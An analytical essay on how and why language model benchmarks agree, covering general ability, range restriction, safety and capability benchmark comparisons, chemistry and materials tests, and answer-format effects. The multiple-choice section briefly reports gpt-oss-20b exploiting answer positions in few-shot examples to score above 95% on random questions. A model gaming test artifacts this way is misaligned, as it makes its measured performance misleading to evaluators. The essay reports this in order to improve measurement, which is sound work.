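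General ability is easy to overlook as an explanation for agreement between benchmarks. *AstroMMBench* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models interpret astronomical images, using 621 multiple-choice questions that 15 experts had reviewed. Scores correlated at 0.82 (Pearson's r) with scores on OpenCompass, a leaderboard for general tasks with images. The researchers take this as support for their benchmark's scientific soundness. But a test of reading ordinary charts would probably correlate with OpenCompass too, so the correlation is good evidence that the questions aren't nonsense but weak evidence that they measure astronomy.

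### How much do benchmarks have in common?

In 1904, the psychologist Spearman found the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain it. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one common component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test scores.

Principal component analysis is a standard way to find such a component. It gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores, choosing the weights so that the total captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If all the benchmarks were perfectly correlated, this total would capture all of that variation.

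Early studies disagreed about how many abilities language models have. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three moderately correlated abilities: reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. A year later, Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor across 591 models. According to Krakauer, this factor explains about 66% of the variance.

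More recent estimates vary with the data. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in scores on ten widely used benchmarks across 156 models. Epoch AI found a share of about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, but its analysis covered more varied benchmarks and estimated many missing scores.

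Subjects also differ in how closely they follow general ability. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimates a separate ability for each of 56 subjects and compares its direction with that of general ability, using the sine of the angle between them. The sine is 0 if the two directions coincide and 1 if they are at right angles. The median was 0.106 and the highest value was 0.749, while professional psychology, prehistory and nutrition were all below 0.02. Most subject scores therefore add little to a general score, but a few add a good deal.

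Some tests seem almost unrelated to general ability. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three neuropsychological tests for language models. Across ten models, the average score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks. But the picture version of one test, in which the model completes a visual pattern, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks.

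### One ability, or many that improve together?

General ability is a statistical summary, and it doesn't prove that models use one faculty for everything. Model size could produce much of the agreement between benchmarks, because larger models do better on almost every test. Kearns found a dominant factor in results from a public leaderboard that appeared to mostly reflect the number of parameters.

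Release date has a similar effect, because newer models are better at most things. Krakauer found that the first principal component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. After he subtracted the score that each model's release date predicted, the first component still explained 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71. Release date therefore explains only part of the agreement between benchmarks.

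Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the rest. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

A weaker second component in Epoch AI's data is slight evidence for the contingent world, because it suggests that a developer's priorities can give its models a distinct profile. Models that score high on this component are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the component's name, "Claudiness", and the bottom five were all OpenAI models. The component was only borderline statistically significant.

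### How the choice of models changes the correlation

Whatever the cause of general ability, a simple calculation shows how strongly it can affect correlations. Suppose that every score has two parts:

score = general part + specific part.

The general part of a model's score is the same on every benchmark. The specific part covers everything else, including knowledge of the subject, skill with the format and measurement noise. If the general part accounts for 70% of the variance in each of two tests, a little less than Haznitrama and colleagues found, and the specific parts are unrelated, the tests have a correlation of 0.70, because only the general part contributes to it. That is close to Epoch AI's median correlation for benchmarks in different categories, even though the two tests share no subject knowledge.

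Now suppose we compare only models of similar ability, so that the standard deviation of the general part is half as large. Its variance falls to a quarter, from 0.70 to 0.175. The specific part still has a variance of 0.30, so the total is 0.475 and the correlation becomes

0.175/0.475 = 0.37.

The tests have not changed. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

Two benchmarks in the same field might also test some of the same subject knowledge. The last column of the table shows the case where half of the specific variance, or 0.15, is common to both tests.

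| Remaining variance of general ability | Correlation if only general ability is shared | Correlation if half the specific part is also shared |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 25% | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.59 |

Both correlations fall as the models become more alike, but the gap between them grows from 0.15 to 0.40. Shared subject knowledge is therefore easier to detect in a group of similar models than in a very mixed group, provided there are enough models and questions to measure the correlations precisely. The calculation assumes that similar models differ in their specific strengths as much as the models in a mixed group do, which may not be true.

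The astronomy benchmark is a real example. Shi and colleagues list OpenCompass scores for 20 of their 25 models. The correlation (r) between astronomy and OpenCompass scores is 0.82 over all 20 models, but only 0.54 over the ten with the highest OpenCompass scores. Among those ten, Ovis2-34B is sixth on OpenCompass and first on astronomy, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B is fifth on OpenCompass and ninth on astronomy. The variance of the OpenCompass scores among the top ten is 36% of the variance among all 20. By the standard formula for range restriction, this narrower spread would lower r to about 0.65. With only ten models, the rest of the drop could easily be chance.

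A wide range of models, by contrast, raises the correlations because, as Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Epoch AI's matrix includes METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks models can complete and has results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

Range restriction may also explain a trend that Krakauer found on four older benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The average correlation was 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the following six months, and 0.43 among four later ones. Krakauer interprets this decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. But newer models have similar scores near the top of older benchmarks, which would lower the correlations even without specialisation. Four models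 are too few to decide between the two explanations.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai and colleagues made the most thorough comparison within and across subjects. They ran 53 models, with up to 685 billion parameters, on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Benchmark papers describe their aims in inconsistent terms, so the researchers assigned each benchmark one of eleven concepts. The four capability concepts were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The seven safety concepts included refusal of harmful requests, bias, privacy and ethics.

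Desai and colleagues dropped the four saturated benchmarks and four more whose scores seemed to depend on following a format. On one of these, bAbI, the prompt called for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong. They then calculated ρ between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks and compared the averages within and across concepts.

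On average, capability benchmarks with the same label agreed no better than those with different labels. The difference was 0.00 when summarization, an outlier, was excluded.

Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they had the same label. Their average ρ within a concept was 0.29 lower than for capability benchmarks, and many correlations between refusal benchmarks or between bias benchmarks were near or below zero. A concept such as bias may have several parts that don't correlate with one another, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made.

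#### One ability or two?

Two benchmarks could rank models alike overall and still differ in which models answer which questions correctly. To check for this, Desai and colleagues analysed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. They used a formula from educational testing in which the probability of a correct answer depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b:

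P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They held back a fifth of the answers and used both versions to predict them. They compared the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities raise AUC a lot, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

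Modeling separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 on average for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Reasoning was therefore no easier to separate from knowledge than from other reasoning.

The method can detect a difference when there is one. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalise it for turning down harmless ones. A cautious model therefore tends to do well on the first and badly on the second. The average ρ between the two groups was −0.42, and modelling separate abilities raised AUC by 0.062.

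#### Shared format

Desai and colleagues next asked whether benchmarks agree because they measure the same concept or because they use the same format. They sorted the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers that a language model judges. In a regression on the correlations between pairs of benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. Both were significant, but format was the better predictor of agreement.

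However, the regression cannot fully separate the effects of subject and format, because all the benchmarks in this group that used a language model as judge were refusal benchmarks, and only one refusal benchmark used another format. That benchmark, a multiple-choice test, ranked models more like the other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal benchmarks. This fits the researchers' conclusion, but it is a single case. Experiments that change the format of the same questions are better evidence.

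Bias benchmarks offer a second comparison. Across those they compared, Desai and colleagues found that the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores for different kinds of bias from the same benchmark than between scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. BBQ and DecodingTrust, for example, both score gender bias and racial bias separately. If these scores measured two distinct kinds of bias, BBQ's gender score should agree better with DecodingTrust's gender score than with BBQ's race score.

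#### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

In a typical BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly.

Burnell and colleagues found in 2023 that BBQ grouped with the reasoning tasks. To test this, Desai and colleagues calculated a relabelling statistic. Ignoring the signs of correlations, it is a benchmark's average correlation with the benchmarks of a proposed concept minus its average correlation with those of its current concept. For BBQ accuracy, the statistic was 0.15 in favour of reasoning over bias (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). As a check, they ran the same test on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, which clearly fitted its current label better than any capability label they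 tried.

BBQ accuracy may measure general ability more than reasoning, since the reasoning benchmarks were hardly distinguishable from the knowledge benchmarks. Either way, a rise in BBQ accuracy may only mean that a model has become more capable. This matters because the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 included BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.

#### What general ability could be hiding

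Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing concepts. Their models ranged from half a billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, so general ability might account for 90% of the variance. Even if half of the remaining 10% were shared subject knowledge, the correlation within a concept would rise by only 0.05. They also split the models by release date, before and after October 2024, and again found almost no difference between correlations within and across concepts. But each group still contained very small and very large models, so the split did little to restrict the range of ability.

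Their labels are also broad. "Reasoning" covers school mathematics, law school admission puzzles and matching database records, and narrower groups might be easier to tell apart. The item-level analysis assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability, which is probably untrue of some.

One proposed way to remove the effect of general ability is to subtract the first principal component from every benchmark and correlate what is left. This works badly with only a few benchmarks. Krakauer tried it with five and found an average correlation of −0.24 between the remainders, which he interprets as a sign of specialised abilities that general ability had masked. But when the component gives all five benchmarks nearly equal weight, as it did here, each model's remainders must add up to about zero. A model that is above expectation on one benchmark must then be below expectation on others,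 which makes an average near −0.25 almost unavoidable. With 48 benchmarks, the same effect would produce an average of only about −0.02.

### Ten strong models

The ten models in the materials science comparison are all large, and most came out in 2025. If their general ability varies a quarter as much, measured by variance, as it would in a broad group, two tests that share only general ability should have an r of about 0.37, or a ρ of 0.36. The ρ between ChemBench's materials questions and MatSci-NLP is close to that, at 0.31. The quarter is an assumption, but not an extreme one, since choosing the top half of the models in the astronomy example reduced the variance to about a third.

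We can also check how much the subject matters for these ten models. The table shows the average ρ between each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro's chemistry part and MedQA, and the expert-made tests in each field, calculated from Gu and colleagues' values.

| Existing benchmark | Six chemistry tests | Five health tests |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (chemistry part) | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| MedQA | 0.31 | 0.33 |

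MedQA agreed with the chemistry tests almost as well as with the health tests, and better than the chemistry benchmark did. The differences are small for a sample of ten models, and the health tests are sections of MMLU-Pro, which may have raised the 0.20. But there is no sign that two benchmarks on the same subject agree better than two on different subjects. A ρ of 0.31 between two materials science benchmarks is therefore no evidence that they measure any of the same knowledge of materials science.

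General ability cannot explain why ChemBench's materials ranking had a ρ of −0.61 with MMLU-Pro's chemistry part and −0.78 with SimpleQA. If general ability alone produced an expected ρ of 0.36, these values would be about 2.8 and 3.6 standard errors below that. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance, even though these are the two lowest of several correlations.

Negative correlations could arise if whatever helps a model on one test goes with weakness on the other. Burnell and colleagues found that, among older models, those with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (r = 0.44) but worse at predicting text (r = −0.50). Such contrasts barely affect the ranking when models vary widely in general ability, but they could determine much of it among ten strong models.

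## Do the benchmarks test different knowledge or different reasoning?

Gu and colleagues attribute the low correlation between ChemBench's materials questions and MatSci-NLP to the two benchmarks testing unrelated areas of knowledge or different kinds of reasoning. Researchers in other fields often explain low correlations the same way. Both explanations are plausible, and data from other benchmarks can partly test them.

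### What "orthogonal" has to mean

Language models' knowledge of any two areas is almost always correlated, because a stronger model is usually better at nearly everything. Calling two areas orthogonal therefore only makes sense if it means they are uncorrelated after controlling for general ability. For example, polymers and fuel cells would be orthogonal if a model that knew more about polymers than its general ability suggests were no more likely to know a lot about fuel cells than other models of the same general ability.

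In the general-plus-specific model, the correlation between two tests is

r = g + (1 − g)s,

where g is the share of the variance in each test that comes from general ability, and s is the correlation between the specific parts. Orthogonal means that s is 0. The ρ of 0.31 corresponds to an r of 0.32, which fits very different values of s. If general ability accounts for 10% of the variance among the ten models, s is 0.25 and the two areas overlap. If it accounts for 32%, s is 0. If it accounts for 50%, s is −0.35, so models that are unusually strong in one area tend to be weak in the other.

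A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that two areas are orthogonal, and they can be orthogonal even when the correlation is high. For example, two orthogonal areas would correlate at 0.70 in a broad group of models with a g of 0.70.

To estimate s, we need a separate measure of general ability, G, such as an average over many unrelated benchmarks. The partial correlation then removes whatever G predicts from both tests:

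(r_XY − r_XG r_YG) / √((1 − r_XG²)(1 − r_YG²)).

Even this does not isolate knowledge. The specific part of a score also includes skill with the format and plain luck.

### How the mix of subfields can change a ranking

Suppose model A answers 80% of polymer questions and 50% of metals questions correctly, and model B answers 60% and 65%. On a benchmark with 70 polymer questions and 30 metals questions, A scores 71% and B scores 61.5%. On one with 30 polymer questions and 70 metals questions, A scores 59% and B scores 63.5%. Both benchmarks are fair tests of polymers and metals, but they rank the two models in opposite orders.

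The reversal is possible only because A is ahead on polymers and B is ahead on metals. If A were ahead on both, it would be ahead on every mixture of the two. So the mixture of subfields can change the ranking only if models rank differently in different subfields. Low scores in a subfield are not enough, because if every model does badly on ceramics, adding ceramics questions lowers all the scores but may not change their order.

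The mix of subjects varies a lot between benchmarks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items, in which a small language model labels each item by subject. Researchers use Chatbot Arena, MixEval and MMLU to summarise general ability, but questions on the humanities and social sciences make up about a quarter of Chatbot Arena and more than half of each of the other two. In the English benchmarks, 65.1% of items fell outside the subjects the benchmark's makers advertised. Some of these mismatches are labelling errors, since the labelling model gets the subject right about 87% of the time.

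Models often change order between very different subjects. Among 15 open-weight models, 29.5% of pairs were ranked in opposite orders in science and "Art & Sports", which corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.41. Pairs with similar overall scores typically differed by 1.2 percentage points overall, but by 4.7 points within a single subject.

The same paper also reports results on random tests of 1,000 items drawn from four mixtures of subjects, with 100 tests for each mixture. A model's average score varied by 3.4 points across the mixtures, and its typical rank differed significantly in 53.3% of comparisons. But with 100 tests per mixture, a very small shift in rank can be statistically significant. A ranking of models on science and sport is also weak evidence about their ranking on alloys and polymers.

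### Do models swap places within materials science?

*OmniMatBench* reports scores for 13 models in 19 subfields of materials science. Much of the variation between subfields arises because some are harder for most models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.557 out of 1 in one subfield and 0.211 in another, which was also the worst subfield for eleven of the other twelve models.

Models also change places between subfields. Claude Opus 4.7 came first in 12 subfields, Gemini 3.1 Pro in five and GPT-5.5 in two. Further down, Grok-4.3 ranked anywhere from third to joint eleventh, and Gemma-4-31B from third to eleventh. Grok led Gemma by 0.158 in one subfield and trailed it by 0.104 in another. An average subfield has 167 questions, which suggests a standard error of roughly 0.03 for each score. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain both gaps, although they are the extremes of many comparisons.

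These swaps have a limited effect on the overall ranking. The average ρ between pairs of subfields, calculated from the published scores, is 0.84 over all 13 models and 0.65 over the six with the best overall scores.

We can also split the 19 subfields into two benchmarks, the first thirteen in the list and the last six. This split is deliberately unfavourable to agreement between the rankings, since Grok clearly beats Gemma on the first part and clearly loses to it on the second. The two rankings still have a ρ of 0.86, and only 10 of the 78 pairs of models change order. Among the best six models, ρ is 0.77.

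So two materials science benchmarks with no subfield in common can agree far better than 0.31. The two parts of OmniMatBench share a format and a scoring rule, which helps them agree but also makes the comparison useful, because subject matter is the main difference between them. The choice of models does not obviously explain the higher agreement, since the two groups cover a similar range. OmniMatBench's runs from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.7, and Gu and colleagues' runs from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5.

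A second materials science benchmark supports the same conclusion. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on textbook problems and reported scores for six broad fields. The average ρ between fields is 0.89 for the questions without images. Processes, which covers joining, shaping and finishing, differs most from the other fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on failure mechanisms but joint sixth on processes, where its score works out to 65 right answers out of 99, nine fewer than GPT-5.

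MatSciBench probably overstates the agreement between fields, because one question can count in several of them. For example, a problem on finding the minimum yield strength of a steel for springs counts under materials, properties and failure mechanisms. Ranking the models within each of the benchmark's 31 subfields might also show more swaps than ranking them within its six broad fields.

### Thirty-five mathematical abilities

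In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) estimated a profile of abilities for each of 41 models and checked whether the profiles also applied to other benchmarks. They used MATH500 and the mathematics parts of MMLU and MMLU-Pro. They divided mathematics into 35 abilities. Some are areas of knowledge, such as algebra or geometry, and others are ways of thinking, such as solving a problem in several steps. A language model marked which abilities each question needs. Experts reviewed the whole list of abilities and spot-checked a tenth of the markings.

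The method extends the formula in which one ability and one difficulty determine the probability of a right answer. Each model now has 35 abilities, and each question has a separate difficulty for each of them. For ability k, the method calculates

x_k = q_k (a_k − d_k) D,

where a_k is the model's ability, d_k is the question's difficulty, and D is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The marker q_k is 1 if the question needs the ability and 0 if it does not, so skill at geometry cannot help with a question marked only as algebra. A small neural network turns the 35 values of x into a probability. Its weights cannot be negative, which ensures that more ability never lowers the predicted chance of success. Training adjusts the abilities, difficulties and weights until the predictions fit the models' real answers.

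Zhang and colleagues then compared estimates of the same ability from different benchmarks. Nineteen abilities had more than ten questions in each of the three benchmarks. The median ρ was 0.66, and for 14 of the 19 abilities, every pair of benchmarks had a ρ above 0.5. A model that looks good at algebra on one benchmark therefore tends to look good at algebra on another.

That does not yet show that algebra is a separate ability, since the same model may also look good at geometry. General ability alone could produce a median of 0.66. The main results do not include the important comparison, which is between two estimates of the same ability and estimates of two different abilities.

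The profiles also predicted answers to new questions. When the abilities came from one benchmark and the questions from another, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A method with a single ability per model scored exactly 0.50, but this is not strong evidence for many abilities, because that method had to treat all new questions as equally difficult. It therefore gave a model the same chance of being right on every question and could not have scored above 0.50. The 35-ability method could learn from the markings that some types of question are hard for every model. A fairer comparison would use a method with one ability per model and a difficulty for each type of question.

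### Four kinds of demand

"Reasoning" covers several demands, and a materials science benchmark can combine them in any proportion. The simplest is recall, such as stating that iron has a body-centred cubic structure at room temperature. The spring problem in MatSciBench requires a derivation. A model must recall that the energy a spring can absorb per unit volume is σ²/2E, where σ is the yield strength and E is the stiffness, then rearrange the formula to calculate that σ is 926 megapascals.

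Tasks based on a supplied text, such as sentence labelling in MatSci-NLP, need less stored knowledge because the text contains the facts. Other questions require the model to manipulate a structure, for instance to count the bonds between two atoms in a molecule. A chemist would look at a drawing, but a language model usually has to work from a line of text.

The best evidence that such differences matter comes from experiments that change the demand and keep the knowledge the same, or nearly so.

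### More reasoning with the same knowledge

*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) introduces ChemIQ, a set of 816 short-answer questions about organic molecules. Most use SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as a string of characters (ethanol is CCO). The tasks include counting carbon atoms, naming molecules, predicting the product of a reaction and working out a structure from spectra.

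Three reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before they answer, got 50% to 57% of the questions right at their highest settings. Models without this training got 3% to 7%. This comparison alone proves little about reasoning, since the models may differ in other ways. But the researchers also ran OpenAI's o3-mini at several reasoning settings. Out of 100 molecules, it named 10 correctly at the low setting, 18 at medium and 29 at high, while GPT-4o named none correctly.

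A model's chemical knowledge does not change between settings, so the extra right answers must come from how it uses that knowledge. Longer reasoning may help a model recall facts it would otherwise miss, but that cannot explain all of the results. Counting carbon atoms requires hardly any knowledge of chemistry, yet GPT-4o got 4% of those questions right while o3-mini got 70% to 92%.

The reasoning models did not handle the structures reliably either. When the researchers rewrote the molecules with the atoms listed in a different order, o3-mini's accuracy at finding the shortest path between two atoms fell by about 40%. The scores also depended on the scoring program, and DeepSeek R1's rose from 24% to 50% when the program extracted final answers better.

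Reasoning and non-reasoning models score similarly on ChemBench. Runcie and colleagues point out that GPT-4o scored 61% and the reasoning model o1 scored 64%. They suggest that models can often eliminate wrong options in multiple-choice questions without much chemical reasoning.

A simple example shows how this could lower a correlation. Suppose five reasoning models and five other models take two tests, and both tests rank the models within each group in the same order. On one test, all the reasoning models come first. On the other, the two groups alternate, starting with a reasoning model. Then ρ is 0.64 and τ is 0.56, although the tests differ only in how much reasoning helps.

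It is unclear how far this applies to Gu and colleagues' ten models. GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and the version of Grok 4 Fast they tested answer without extended reasoning. Some others, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, can run with or without it. If all ten ran without it, this difference could not have affected the correlation, although the models could still differ in how well they handle derivations or supplied texts.

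### Different abilities within chemistry

*ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) scored ten models on six chemical abilities, using 203 difficult questions, mainly about organic chemistry. GPT-5 came first in relating structure to properties, predicting which of several possible reactions occurs, and thinking in three dimensions, but fifth in recognising types of reaction and generating structures. The ranking for generating structures has a ρ of 0.58 with the ranking for three-dimensional thinking, but is identical to the ranking for recognising reactions. Those two rankings agree partly because many questions count towards more than one ability.

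These swaps are larger than most swaps between fields in MatSciBench, which suggests that the kind of task matters more than the topic. But the tasks also differ in how models must write their answers. Differences on questions with SMILES answers accounted for about 82% of the variance in the total score. GPT-5 may have ranked lower at generating structures because it reasons less well about them, or because it makes more mistakes in the notation.

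Results on a set of 50 simpler questions support the idea that knowing a compound and writing its structure are separate skills. Reasoning models predicted properties correctly about 90% of the time, but when Hu and colleagues asked the ten models to turn a compound's common name into SMILES, accuracy ranged from 29% to 57%.

### Supplying the facts

Another way to separate knowledge from reasoning is to give the model the facts it needs. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) wrote *FDARxBench* with help from reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration. It contains questions about 700 drug labels, the official US documents on prescription medicines. Some questions need one fact, while others, called multi-hop questions, need information from two sections of a label.

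Across ten models, multi-hop scores had a Pearson correlation of −0.41 with scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the two tests measure different abilities, because MedQA rewards memorised knowledge and their multi-hop questions require inference from a text. But they note that with ten models, a correlation must be above about 0.63 or below about −0.63 to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.83 to 0.30, so the true correlation could be weakly positive.

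The rankings may also differ because GPT-4o-mini, one of the ten models tested, wrote most of the questions and their reference answers. When the models received the relevant passages, it came first on the multi-hop questions with 82.2%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 80.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 72.8%. Such a small model is unlikely to be the best at reasoning about drug labels. More likely, it was easier for the model to match answers written in its own style, and a weak model near the top of the list would lower the correlation with MedQA.

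In a better test of the idea from the same paper, the models answered the same questions twice, once from memory and once with the relevant passages provided. The topic and grading stayed the same, so only the need to remember the label changed. The ρ between the two rankings, calculated from the published scores, is 0.80 for multi-hop questions and 0.64 for single-fact questions. On the single-fact questions, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first from memory but sixth with the passages.

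Supplying the facts therefore reorders the models, even in a group that ranges from an 8-billion-parameter model to some of the largest, but it does not make the two rankings unrelated. The correlation of 0.64 is imprecise, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.92. When given the passages, all ten models scored between 77.6% and 81.7% on single-fact questions, so small differences decided their order.

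MedGUIDE's questions on cancer care describe a patient and ask for the next step according to a published guideline. Its scores had a ρ of 0.85 with a medical knowledge test and 0.71 with IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. Li and colleagues infer that both medical knowledge and instruction-following contribute to a model's score.

General ability could explain the 0.71 correlation between MedGUIDE and IFEval just as well, because models that know more medicine also tend to follow instructions better. How much of the correlation remains after controlling for medical knowledge depends on how strongly the knowledge test correlates with IFEval. If they correlate at 0.8, the partial correlation is only 0.09, so instruction-following adds almost nothing beyond medical knowledge. If they correlate at 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.47, so instruction-following adds a good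 deal.

Li and colleagues found more convincing evidence by putting the relevant guideline into the prompt. Most models improved, and the medical model Meditron-70B doubled its score from 0.230 to 0.462. Missing knowledge of the guideline had evidently caused much of its difficulty. But it still failed on more than half of the test with the guideline in the prompt, so it also had trouble applying the rules. Further training on the guidelines, without putting them in the prompt, helped most models only a little.

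### Which explanation has better evidence?

Evidence from materials science directly supports the knowledge explanation, but the effect is small. Models swap places between subfields, so a benchmark's choice of subfields can determine which of two similar models ranks higher. But in OmniMatBench, even a split designed to produce disagreement gives a ρ of 0.77 among the best six models. If ChemBench's materials questions and MatSci-NLP differed only in subject matter, a correlation as low as 0.31 would be surprising, although chance has a large effect on a correlation across only ten models.

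The evidence for different kinds of reasoning is stronger, but it comes from chemistry and medicine. Experiments there found that more reasoning time helps a model a great deal on some questions, and that supplying the facts changes how models rank. These effects were observed directly rather than inferred from a low correlation.

For the materials science pair, Gu and colleagues infer both explanations from the correlation they are trying to explain. One benchmark tests knowledge and the other is very probably a sentence-labelling task, which favours the reasoning explanation. But "reasoning" may be too strong a word for that difference, and the two tests also differ in format.

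### Crossing topics with tasks

The two benchmarks differ in topic and task at the same time, so no analysis of their two rankings can separate the effects. A crossed design would add the two missing combinations:

| Topic | Knowledge questions | Sentence labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Materials science in general | ChemBench's materials questions | Missing |
| Solid oxide fuel cells | Missing | MatSci-NLP's sentence task |

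Experts would write knowledge questions about fuel cells and label sentences from papers on many other materials. The same models would then take these two new tests and the two existing benchmarks, which gives six pairs of tests to correlate. Two pairs share a topic, two share a task, and two share neither.

Pairs of tests that share neither topic nor task show how much agreement general ability produces by itself. The knowledge explanation predicts more agreement than this between tests on the same topic, even when their tasks differ, while the reasoning explanation predicts more between tests with the same task, even when their topics differ. Both could be right, in which case the larger increase in agreement shows which matters more.

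Ten models would be too few to show whether the tests differ in knowledge or in reasoning. Suppose tests that share neither a topic nor a type of reasoning correlate at 0.37, and tests that share a topic correlate at 0.68. Similar models would produce these figures if knowledge of the topic explained half of the variance that the unrelated tests don't share. Treating the correlations as independent, a researcher would need about 80 models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer might be enough, because the same models take every test. Each test would also need several hundred questions, since the noise in a test as short as ChemBench's 84 questions would obscure part of the difference.

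Format is the main complication. If all the knowledge questions are multiple-choice and all the labelling tasks are yes-or-no, tests with the same task may rank models more similarly only because they share a format. The researchers would have to use one format throughout, such as four options for every item, and make sure that "no" is not nearly always the right label.

An easier experiment, without writing new questions, would be to give models ChemBench's materials questions twice, once unchanged and once with a textbook paragraph containing the necessary facts, much as Xiong and colleagues did with drug labels. Topic, format and scoring would stay the same. If the ranking with the paragraphs were much closer to MatSci-NLP's than the original ranking is, the need to recall facts would explain a good part of why the two benchmarks disagree.

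## How much of the disagreement comes from format, scoring and training?

Two tests of the same science can rank models differently because of how they present questions, how they score answers, or how much each model has been trained on that kind of task. Desai and colleagues found in a regression that agreement between benchmarks was more closely associated with format than with concept, but they could not fully separate the two. Experiments that keep the questions and change only the format, the scoring or the training give better evidence of these effects.

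### Multiple choice without the letters

A multiple-choice test gives a model clues besides the question. To find out how much models rely on them, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, generated 1,000 questions and four options for each from random words. They marked one option correct at random, so accuracy should be near 25%. Test prompts often begin with a few solved examples. When the researchers put the option marked correct in the same position in the examples and in the question, some models scored above 95%. In its reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b openly used the example answers.

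The researchers' alternative protocol removes most of these clues. It marks every option with a dash instead of a letter, and the model has to write out its chosen answer in full. A small language model then finds the option closest in meaning to that answer. On the random questions, this lowered the median accuracy of the 13 models by 12.5 to 52 points, although some still scored around 50%.

Nowak and colleagues tested 13 open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on real benchmarks under both protocols. The benchmarks included CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), ARC (school science), MMLU-Pro and GPQA (the larger set that includes GPQA Diamond). They ran each benchmark with its options in the original order and again with the right answer moved to each position in turn. The table shows the correlations under the standard protocol and then the new one, calculated from the published scores.

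| Pair | ρ, average of all orders | τ, average of all orders | ρ, original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA and ARC | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.54 → 0.67 | 0.66 → 0.88 |
| GPQA and CommonsenseQA | 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.65 → 0.85 |
| GPQA and MMLU-Pro | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.73 → 0.87 |
| CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.77 → 0.67 | 0.86 → 0.93 |
| ARC and CommonsenseQA | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.93 → 0.90 |
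| ARC and MMLU-Pro | 0.87 → 0.90 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.93 → 0.92 |

The GPQA ranking agrees clearly better with the ARC and CommonsenseQA rankings under the new protocol. In the original order, about two-fifths of the improvement comes from one model, gpt-oss-20b, which ranked third on GPQA but ninth on the other two under the standard protocol.

CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro agree less when the scores are averaged over all orders of the answer options. Nowak and colleagues suggest that many MMLU-Pro questions need knowledge but little reasoning, and that the old format had hidden this difference between the benchmarks. But the same pair agrees better under the new protocol when the options are in their original order, the order testers normally use. The drop in agreement may well be noise, since the comparison covers only 13 models.

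A shared format can also inflate the correlation between two tests. A model that exploits the same clue on both tests gains on both, and removing the clue lowers the correlation. The researchers included exam questions in French, German, Italian and Spanish, and the average ρ between these and the four English benchmarks fell slightly under the new protocol, from 0.83 to 0.81.

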